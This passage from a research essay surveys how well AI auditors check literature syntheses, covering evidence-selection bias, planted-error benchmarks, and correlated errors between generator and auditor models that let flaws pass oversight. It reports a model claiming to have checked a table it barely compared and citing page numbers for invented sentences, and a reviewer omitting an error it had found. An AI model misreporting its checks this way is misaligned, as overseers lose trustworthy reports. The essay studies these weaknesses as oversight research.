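*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to measure this bias, called Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS). The method starts from a *candidate pool*, a fixed list of all the documents that the agent could have used. Each document has a score between −1 and 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. CESS is designed to estimate the average score of the whole pool from the few documents that the agent opened.

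CESS first predicts a score for every document in the pool, using only information available before the search, and averages the predictions. It then corrects that average with what the agent read:

1. For each document opened, subtract its predicted score from its actual score.
2. Divide the result by the number of documents in the pool, by the probability that the agent would choose that document, and by the probability that the search would last until that round.
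3. Add up these results and divide by the maximum number of rounds.
4. Add a fraction of this correction, often about half, to the average prediction.

The division in step 2 gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to open. For example, in a pool of ten, CESS multiplies the prediction error by 0.2 for a top result with a 50% chance of selection, and by 5 for a document with a 2% chance. The second document gets more weight because it represents many others that the agent would usually pass over. One unlikely document could therefore change the result a lot, so step 4 uses only part of the correction.

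Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from MS2, a benchmark built from medical systematic reviews, and on a public research agent that searched for evidence on 36 other questions. They put the supporting documents first in some runs and the opposing ones first in others to see how much the order affected each estimate.

| | Average of documents read | Prediction alone | CESS |
|---|---|---|---|
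| MS2: average error | 0.174 | 0.257 | 0.158 |
| MS2: change when the order is reversed | 0.245 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Public agent: average error | 0.573 | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| Public agent: change when the order is reversed | 0.585 | 0 | 0.075 |

Compared with averaging the documents read, CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on MS2 and 60.1% with the public agent. It reduced the effect of document order by 39.4% and 87.2%, respectively. But the correction contributed little to the larger gains with the public agent. There, the predictions alone had almost as small an error as CESS, without using anything the agent had read. On MS2, the predictions alone were worse than a simple average, and combining them with the documents read did help.

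The method requires that someone know the whole pool, that the search software record the probability of each choice, and that every document have some chance of selection. An auditor that receives only a finished report has none of this information. If the agent could not reach some of the documents, CESS gives a range instead of a single figure. For example, if the reachable documents average 0.3 and a fifth of the pool is out of reach, the true average could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. If two fifths are out of reach, the range is −0.22 to 0.58, so even the direction of the evidence is uncertain.

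An auditor could build a pool by combining its own search results with the synthesis's references. The MS2 questions had only about 16 candidate studies each, few enough for an auditor to read in full. CESS makes more sense for pools too large to read. Either way, the pool would still lack any trial that both searches missed. In their tests, Xiao and colleagues give every document equal weight, so a small trial counts as much as a large one, although the method allows other weights.

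### When studies disagree

A wider search will often find studies that contradict the ones the synthesis cites. The usual support check misses these conflicts because it passes a claim if any one source supports it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) compares each claim with every document separately and flags the claim if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. A claim that acknowledges both sides can still pass, because a document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it. For example, the method would flag "naps improve memory in older adults" but not "some studies find that naps improve memory, but the largest found no effect".

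On 2,293 test examples, this method detected 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of its flags were correct. More than half of the examples came from datasets that create conflicts with altered or false passages. These conflicts may be easier to recognise than a disagreement between two real trials. An auditor would also need to run the check on the studies from its own search.

Models find it much harder to decide which side has the better evidence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with a few research abstracts. The models tended to understate disagreement. Of the conflicts that differences in study conditions could explain, they classified 30% as no conflict, and they treated 35% of the unexplained conflicts as explainable.

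For the unexplained conflicts, human reviewers had chosen the conclusion with the stronger evidence, for example by preferring a randomised trial to a preliminary study. Even when the researchers told the models that the studies conflicted and how to handle this, the models reached the reviewers' conclusion only 4% to 34% of the time. In 69% of the failures the researchers analysed, the model did not commit to a main conclusion.

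This caution is less of a problem in an auditor than in a system that has to answer the question. If the nap synthesis claims a benefit and the auditor finds a large trial that showed none, the auditor can report the conflict and describe each study's size and design without deciding which is right. Understating the conflict would do more harm, because the reader might never learn that the trial exists.

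## Misstatements that auditors catch and human reviewers miss

An auditor that flags only errors a careful reader would have found saves time but doesn't make the literature review more reliable. Researchers measure what readers miss by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers report.

### How many planted errors peer reviewers find

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial in which 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, received the same three papers. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70%. Some reviewers took a short course or worked through a self-taught package during the trial, which made little difference.

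The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that reviewers in a *BMJ* trial of the same two kinds of training spent an average of 117 minutes per manuscript with training and 109 without. That is enough time to read a paper closely, but not to open most of the sources it cites.

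The *BMJ* errors concerned the methods of the paper under review. Misstated evidence is probably harder to notice, because the sentence can look correct until someone opens the cited source. The medical misquotations that Baethge and Jergas counted were all in published articles.

### Critics for summaries and code

The idea of using a model to find what people miss predates current research agents. In part of a 2022 experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and to record the flaw. Other people then looked for flaws in those summaries and found the recorded one 27% of the time unaided and 45% when they could see up to eight critiques from a model.

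The summary writers also judged whether the other criticisms were valid. They accepted 73% of those from unaided readers and 71% of those from readers who had the model's critiques, so the model's help did not noticeably lower the quality of what people reported. Raters found the model's critiques less helpful than human ones on average, but the model's critiques still helped people find flaws they had overlooked.

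*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that two OpenAI models caught far more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. One was ordinary ChatGPT, and the other was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors planted subtle bugs in this code and tried to choose ones that an earlier critic model missed at least one time in three. The reviewers were other contractors with a median of five years' experience programming in Python, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

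On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Preference is a weaker measure than the number of bugs caught, because style also affects it. A person had already found each of these natural errors once, so this set is easier for people than the planted bugs.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic flagged a problem, another person rechecked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating, whereas a second person working without critiques rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Some of that difference may come from which answers the critic flagged.

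The critics also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique, and could delete, edit or add comments, caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, though still more than people working alone. The contractors contributed mainly by removing bad comments, since they deleted comments much more often than they added them.

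### Mistakes in published AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, applied a similar approach to research papers that had already passed peer review. Their checker runs GPT-5 once to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text, and again to recheck each reported mistake and remove likely false alarms. Neither pass covers matters of opinion, such as novelty and experimental design.

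The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues, and at least one in 99.2% of them. To estimate precision, the researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To estimate the detection rate, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60%. If both rates held across all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60 = 6.5 mistakes. This estimate is rough because the 60 papers all had at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake and may not be typical.

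Most of the confirmed mistakes were small, and a peer reviewer may have noticed a wrong equation number without mentioning it. But the researchers considered 86 of the 263 mistakes substantive. One paper on optimal control divided one probability distribution by another, and the result is undefined for the kind of policy it studied. This invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. Peer reviewers at a major conference had missed the mistake, but the checker caught it.

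In an example closer to a literature audit, the checker caught a paper that described a dataset as containing 30 million pairs when it contained about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct figure in training, which an auditor can't count on for obscure sources.

Many of the false alarms came from converting PDFs to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula as wrong. Another false alarm came from a paper that used the letter *Z* for a quantity that other papers usually write differently. A person can dismiss such flags quickly. The whole check cost less than 50 cents per paper.

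### Why benchmark results range from 12% to 81%

Other researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and measured how many of them models find. Their results differ widely, partly because some errors are harder to find than others. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used only errors that invalidate one of a paper's key claims, and its filters rejected about 95% of the errors that GPT-5 proposed. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) threw out a first set of errors in psychology papers because the models found them too easily, then added harder ones, partly by deleting information that a reader would need. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) altered formulas, claims, reasoning and experiments in papers from eight fields.

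The instructions also vary. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems that write general reviews and counted an error as caught only if the review listed it as a weakness. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open models with an ordinary review request and again with an added instruction to cross-check numbers, figures and tables. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, compared twelve systems, testing some with both a one-sentence request and hundreds of lines of instructions.

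| Test | Planted errors | Share caught by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 in AI papers | 60% (only one system tested) |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 in machine-learning papers | 39% with ten guesses, 9% with one |
| *ProReviewer* | 115, one per paper | 27% |
| Alharbi | 145 in machine-learning papers | 12%, or 22% when told to verify (average of two models) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Errors in papers from eight fields | 72% |
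| Litvak | 100 in psychology papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 in astrophysics papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 in machine-learning papers | 81% |

The results above 70% come from 2026 systems that use GPT-5.5 or a mixture of recent models. These systems caught more than twice the share of errors that the *BMJ* reviewers did, but the papers and errors were different, and none of these tests measured how many of the same errors people would catch. McAleese and colleagues' study of code is better evidence that a model can outperform paid reviewers, because the model and the reviewers looked for the same bugs.

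Detailed instructions more than doubled the share of errors that the same model caught. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code with two different prompts, keeping the model and tools the same. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, it caught 29% of the astrophysics errors and 34% of the machine-learning errors. With detailed instructions, it caught 61% and 73%. On the astrophysics papers, the agent with the short request only read each PDF and replied, while the one with detailed instructions wrote and ran 21 multi-line scripts to check results.

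Dividing the paper into passages helps too. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the errors when it reviewed a whole paper at once, and 72% when software gave it one passage at a time, along with the neighboring passages and a running summary of definitions and claims.

A system that catches many errors can also leave people with a lot to read. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 errors but made 512 comments on ten papers. Many of the other comments may be correct, since the original papers had faults of their own, but nobody checked them. In a public trial of the system that Nguyen and colleagues tested, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked. Most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

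### How many misstated citations auditors find

Most of the errors in these benchmarks are in a paper's own mathematics, numbers or reasoning. Zubeldia and colleagues also planted 90 misstated citations, 45 in each field, which range from slightly misquoting a value in the source to reversing its conclusion.

In astrophysics, the researchers' own system, Skepthical, caught 47% of the misstated citations, and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical opens the cited paper for every key claim that relies on one. Claude Code had detailed instructions and access to the same papers, but never opened any of the papers. In machine learning, Skepthical caught 53%, while three systems that were not required to open the sources caught 58–60%.

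The researchers suggest that the models know the machine-learning literature better than the astrophysics literature. General knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 misstated citations in machine learning, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. Opening the source therefore matters most for specialised literature, where a human reviewer is also less likely to know the cited paper.

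Even the best systems missed at least 40% of the misstated citations. By contrast, the judges that Leung and colleagues tested rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations when they received each claim together with its source. The two sets of errors differ, but the gap suggests that many misses happen before the system compares a claim with its source, for example because it did not select the claim for checking.

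On the untouched papers, Skepthical raised 106 flags in astrophysics and 99 in machine learning. A process that relied mostly on other models judged only 2.8% and 4.0% of them, respectively, clearly false. These percentages are shares of flags, whereas the false-alarm rates given earlier are shares of sound claims, so the two can't be compared directly. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

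In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu used a weaker checker, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to examine 2,898 citations of 100 highly cited biomedical articles. The model judged 981 of them (34%) to be erroneous, twice the rate that Baethge and Jergas estimated from manual checks.

The checker's own errors could account for much of the difference. On a set of citations labelled by people, it found 113 of 220 known errors (51%) and was right about 69% of all citations. An earlier version, which received the whole cited article at once, found only 55 of the 220 but was also 69% accurate. The later version found 58 more errors at the same accuracy, so it must also have wrongly flagged roughly 58 more sound citations.

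The true error rate can be estimated from the share of citations flagged. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

true error rate = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

The audit's summary does not give the false-alarm rate, *f*. If between 10% and 40% of the labelled citations were wrong, an accuracy of 69% implies that *f* is between about 29% and 19%. The true error rate among the 2,898 citations would then be between 22% and 45%, and between a third and two thirds of the 981 flags would be correct.

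The labels are also uncertain, because people judging whether a citation was accurate agreed only modestly more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.31). Another reader may therefore have agreed with the checker on some of its apparent errors.

### Planted errors in a data-extraction table

A model can also approve errors that are easy to check. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024 to check a table of information that a researcher had copied from ten documents on health and urban planning. They gave the model the documents, and it described the table as accurate and suggested minor changes.

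The researchers then planted errors and asked the model again, this time telling it to compare each entry carefully with its source. They changed publication dates, listed the wrong type of policy, swapped entries between rows and columns, and inserted random sentences. The model caught two of the 39 errors. It confirmed nine of the ten wrong dates and missed every swap. It also gave page numbers for the misplaced entries and for two of the random sentences, even though those sentences were not in the documents.

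The model gave the altered table much the same approval as the sound one, which suggests that it compared few entries with the sources. The task should have suited an auditor, since the sources were available and a date is either right or wrong. But each request covered five documents and many columns, and nothing forced the model to look up each entry. Checking each entry separately would probably have worked better.

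A text search could have caught some of these errors, because the entries in the swapped columns were supposed to be word-for-word excerpts. It would have shown that the random sentences, and the excerpts assigned to the wrong document, did not appear in the documents they were attributed to. If an auditor has to quote the passage behind each verdict, the same kind of search can confirm that the passage exists before a person sees the report.

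Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so its 5% detection rate is a poor guide to current models. But more capable systems can still fail to compare claims with their sources, as Claude Code did when it didn't open the astrophysics sources. An auditor should keep a record of which sources it opened and which claims it compared with them, because its statement that a claim is correct doesn't show that it checked.

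### Errors people did not look for and errors they could not find

A reviewer can miss an error because she did not check the claim, or because she checked it and did not recognise the error. An auditor is much more useful in the first case. If a reviewer checks a share *q* of the claims and recognises a share *h* of the errors in them, she catches *q* × *h* of all the errors. An auditor that checks every claim and recognises a share *a* of the errors catches more than she does whenever *a* is greater than *q* × *h*.

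In the earlier example, a synthesis has 200 claims, 30 of them misstated, and each claim takes five minutes to check. A reviewer with 110 minutes, about what the *BMJ* reviewers spent, can check 22 claims, or 11%. Suppose she recognises 95% of the errors she checks, while the auditor recognises only 60%.

| | Reviewer with 110 minutes | Reviewer who checks everything (17 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer catches alone | 3 | 28 or 29 |
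| Errors the auditor catches alone | 18 | 18 |
| Extra errors the auditor contributes | 16 | 1 |

The auditor is much worse than the reviewer at judging a claim, but in the first case it catches 16 errors that the reviewer misses, because she never reached most of the claims. In the second case, it catches only one that she misses. These figures assume that the auditor is equally likely to catch the errors she recognises and the ones she doesn't. If both struggle with the same claims, the auditor adds even less in the second case.

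Published results suggest that people often miss errors because they don't look for them. McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' code reviews to learn why the model had done better. The most important reason was that people made fewer comments. The second was gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular programming libraries, and the third was the difficulty of the bugs.

Inexperienced reviewers can also do better when a tool shows them where to look. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared journals' usual peer review with review by trained early-career researchers who used an online tool based on CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. The early-career researchers detected inadequate reporting more accurately. They presumably knew less than many of the journals' reviewers, but the tool made them consider each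 item.

Models also miss some errors that they could recognise because they don't look for them. Telling Alharbi's two models to verify the paper's claims raised their detection rate from 12% to 22%, though they still missed most of the errors. A model can also find an error and fail to report it. The ProReviewer paper describes cases in which the system identified the planted error in its working log but left it out of the review. An auditor should therefore report a verdict on every claim it checks, even if the reader sees only the doubtful ones at first.

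A team can test why its reviewers missed errors by showing them each misstated claim next to the relevant passage from the source and asking for a new verdict. If the reviewers now see the errors, they mainly needed more time or help choosing what to check. If they still don't, an auditor's flag may not help them, because they can't tell whether it is right.

### Where an auditor adds most and least

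An auditor should add most when a text contains many small claims, the sources are available, a written standard determines the right answer, and the human reviewers have little time. A cited literature synthesis often meets these conditions. A person comparing several hundred sentences with their sources gets tired and starts to skip some, but software can easily run each comparison separately.

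An auditing model should add least when recognising the error takes knowledge that is not in the text or its sources. The mistaken definition of the Spanish plume was one such error. Litvak's test includes a similar case from psychology, in which he removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing an analysis plan in advance) and about reporting all measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results they liked. No system raised the issue, although Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would have.

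The table applies this to invented errors in the nap synthesis:

| Error | What a reviewer needs to do | Who is more likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the study's size as 30,000 instead of 3,000 | Compare one number with the source | Auditor |
| It applies a result for short sleepers to everyone | Read the full results and follow a written rule about qualifiers | Auditor, if it reads the right passage |
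| It relies on a trial that lost a third of its participants, without mentioning this | Judge whether the loss could have biased the result | Specialist, or an auditor with a checklist |
| It relies on a memory test that researchers in the field no longer trust | Know the history of the test | Specialist |
| It concludes that naps work because six small trials outnumber one large one | Weigh the trials by size and quality | Specialist |

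The last three rows have less direct evidence than the first two. Planted-error tests need errors with a definite answer, so they tend to leave out these judgements. Zubeldia and colleagues, for example, did not test whether systems could judge if experiments were adequate or notice missing controls. The best evidence on weighing studies comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that models usually failed to favour the stronger evidence in unexplained conflicts between biomedical studies.

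*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received an AI review alongside the human ones. Among the reviewers and senior committee members who answered a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but considered them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. The survey recorded the opinions of people who chose to respond and did not count confirmed errors.

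Some judgements about study quality can become objective checks. For example, a specialist can decide in advance that a literature review must mention it if a cited trial lost more than a fifth of its participants, and an auditor can then apply that rule to every cited trial. A specialist still has to decide whether a particular loss matters and whether a fifth is the right limit for that kind of trial.

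## When generator and auditor make the same mistake

An auditor helps only if it rejects false claims that the generator accepted. In the nap example, the generator turned a result for short sleepers into a claim about older adults in general. If the auditor also treats the study as support for the general claim, it won't flag the error. A false claim that both models accept is a *shared error*. In the audit, it looks the same as a true claim that both models accept.

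### Calculating the rate of shared error

The rate of shared error depends on how often each model accepts false claims and how much their mistakes overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for this rate.

Suppose there were 150 misstatements the generator could have made while writing the 200-claim synthesis. It accepted 30 of them (20%), which ended up in the text, and rejected the other 120. If shown all 150, the auditor would accept 15 (10%). In the synthesis, it would miss any of those 15 that the generator also accepted.

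To derive the formula, let E₁ equal 1 when the generator accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one, and let E₂ do the same for the auditor. Their averages are p₁ and p₂, the shares of false claims that each model accepts. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of shared error, which Gorbett and colleagues call *false agreement* (FA). The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the error correlation, ρ. A quantity that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

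FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlation. FA cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because the false claims that both models accept are among those the stricter model accepts.

In the example, p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.1, so p₁p₂ is 0.02 and the two square roots are 0.4 and 0.3. If ρ is 0.3, FA is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.056. Dividing FA by p₁ gives 0.28, so the auditor misses 28% of the generator's errors.

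| | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.3 | Upper bound (ρ = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that both models accept | 2% | 5.6% | 10% |
| Generator's errors that the auditor misses | 3 of 30 (10%) | about 8 of 30 (28%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Flags, including 17 false alarms | 44 | 39 | 32 |
| Error rate among the claims that pass | 2% | 5% | 9% |

### Why a benchmark understates the miss rate

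In every column of the table, the auditor accepts 10% of the 150 false claims, so a benchmark would report a 10% miss rate for each. The benchmark can't show which column applies because it tests the auditor on false claims in general, including altered claims that no model had mistaken for true.

The generator has already rejected the false claims it could recognise, so the errors left in its review are mostly ones it couldn't. If the auditor recognises mostly the same false claims as the generator, it will be bad at recognising most of the errors that remain.

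Dividing the formula by p₁ shows how the miss rate depends on the generator:

miss rate = p₂ + ρ√(p₂(1 − p₂))√((1 − p₁) ÷ p₁)

The last factor grows as p₁ shrinks. Suppose a better generator accepts 5% of the false claims. At the same correlation of 0.3, the auditor would miss 49% of that generator's errors. The synthesis would still improve, with seven or eight misstatements instead of 30, and about four would get past the auditor instead of eight. But the audit would contribute less, and a miss rate measured on the old generator would no longer apply.

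*Variation in Verification* (2025) found a similar effect when it paired 15 generators with 15 verifiers. Weak generators often made surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, which made their wrong answers easy for verifiers to reject. Stronger generators made fewer such errors, so their mistakes were harder to catch.

Measuring the miss rate therefore requires a labelled sample of the current generator's claims, including ones the auditor passed. In the example, someone who checked only the flagged claims would find about 22 real errors and 17 false alarms, but would not know about the other eight errors.

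### Revising until the auditor passes the text

A developer can have the generator revise flagged claims and resubmit the text until the auditor flags nothing. At ρ = 0.3, the first audit catches about 22 of the 30 misstatements. Even if the generator corrects all 22, the other eight will probably pass every later audit, because neither those claims nor the auditor has changed. The text would then pass the final audit with those eight misstatements still in it.

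Revision can also add errors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied a loop in which one model keeps answering a question until another accepts the answer. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the final answers approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. In the running example, about 95% of the claims that pass are right. If the generator rewrote every flagged claim from scratch until it passed, with the same 15% chance of error each time, the finished text would contain about ten errors, two more than the first audit missed. The total would be about four if the models' errors were independent and about 18 at the upper bound.

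Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained little from checking their own answers. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing, possibly because they already check their work while answering.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small open models answer questions about medical images, then check and revise their own answers in a five-round loop. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them. This is an unusually bad case, since the same models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average in a single check.

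Repeating the audit doesn't solve the problem either. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judge models could decide whether AI research reports and coding work met specific requirements. Taking a majority vote over several runs of the same judge improved accuracy, but nearly all of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Voting removes random errors but can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

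*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) calls the general pattern *blind-spot conservation*. It conjectures that a loop with an unchanging verifier reduces the errors the verifier can detect and leaves the others in place. The consequences can be worse in the setting the paper studies, where a cheap model learns from a verifier's decisions. If wrong answers that the verifier accepted become training examples, the model learns to repeat them. A developer who trained a generator on literature reviews that had passed an audit would run the same risk.

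False alarms are another hazard. In the example, 17 of the 39 flags concern sound claims, and a generator that acts on every flag may damage them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that automatic revision based on imprecise feedback can make a text worse. It recommends checking repairs against something outside the revision loop. For a literature review, a person could compare each revised claim with its source.

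### How strongly models' errors are correlated

The example assumed a correlation of 0.3. Several studies have measured how much models' mistakes overlap, but none covered one model auditing another's literature review.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards:

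| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

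These percentages are not values of ρ, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. But they matter for audits, because an auditor can catch the generator's mistake even when it makes a different one itself. If the generator gives a study's size as 30,000 and the auditor misreads the correct figure of 3,000 as 300, the auditor will still flag the claim. A shared error requires both models to be wrong in the same way, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they often are.

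Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because the grader marked shared mistakes as correct. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, because the grader marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong. An auditor less accurate than the generator may therefore raise false alarms as well as miss errors.

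#### Similar models receive higher scores

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges are more generous to models that resemble them. To measure resemblance, they developed *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two accurate models will often agree just because both are usually right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so chance agreement is 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 75% of the questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28, compared with 0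 for independent models. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

Goel and colleagues had 9 judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong. The judges had to rely on their own knowledge. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which let the researchers measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

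Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, partly because the more similar models were also more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%.

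The judges had no reference material, whereas an auditor doing a support check has the source. That probably reduces the effect, because the auditor can consult the text instead of relying on its training. The effect should matter most when the auditor has only an abstract or when the verdict depends on background knowledge of the field. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

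#### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on natural language inference, the core task in a support check. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the nine. The formula, which comes from survey statistics, is

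effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18. If φ stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong label.

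When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, well above their usual accuracy. But if their errors were independent, their unanimous verdicts would almost never be wrong.

The result held on two other inference datasets, with 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, since the datasets include many items on which people disagree. That can't explain the whole result, because the human annotators had 5.8 effective votes on the main dataset. The panel included older models such as GPT-4o, so a panel of current models might do better or worse.

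#### Text outputs and internal readouts

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation on false claims, which the formula requires. In their November 2026 study, 15 open models from five families judged whether claims from five datasets were true. The researchers took each model's verdict from its text output and from a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. If models that give the same wrong answer differ internally, their probes might share fewer errors.

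| | Text outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both models accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Amount expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Amount added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Error correlation (ρ) | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Probes shared fewer errors than text outputs, but almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs, and with a second type of probe the correlation was clearly higher. The comparison favours probes in one respect, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims, whereas their only change to the text outputs was to adjust how readily each model answered yes. Without that adjustment, both models' text outputs accepted 30.2% of false claims.

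Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate one's mistakes. Both probes made the other 60%, so comparing their verdicts would not have revealed them, although some could show up as self-contradictions. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% of false claims depending on the models and the dataset, so an average is a poor estimate for a particular generator and auditor.

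In the study, each model separately judged a fixed set of claims. The study didn't test how one model judges another model's text, where Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may correlate more. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and reasoning might change both their accuracy and how much their mistakes overlap.

#### A more encouraging result

Peng and colleagues found less overlap among the errors of three newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 91 and 95 out of 100 at judging whether research reports met specific requirements, and the average overlap between their errors was 16.1%. Peng and colleagues conclude that the errors depend more on the model than on how hard a requirement is to judge.

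The overlap is low partly because the judges make few mistakes and so have few in common. If overlap means the number of items that both judges got wrong divided by the number that at least one got wrong, independent judges with error rates like these would overlap by only about 4%. An overlap of 16% would correspond to a ρ of about 0.2, lower than in the other studies but not zero.

The running example shows what these correlations could mean for an audit if they carried over to it:

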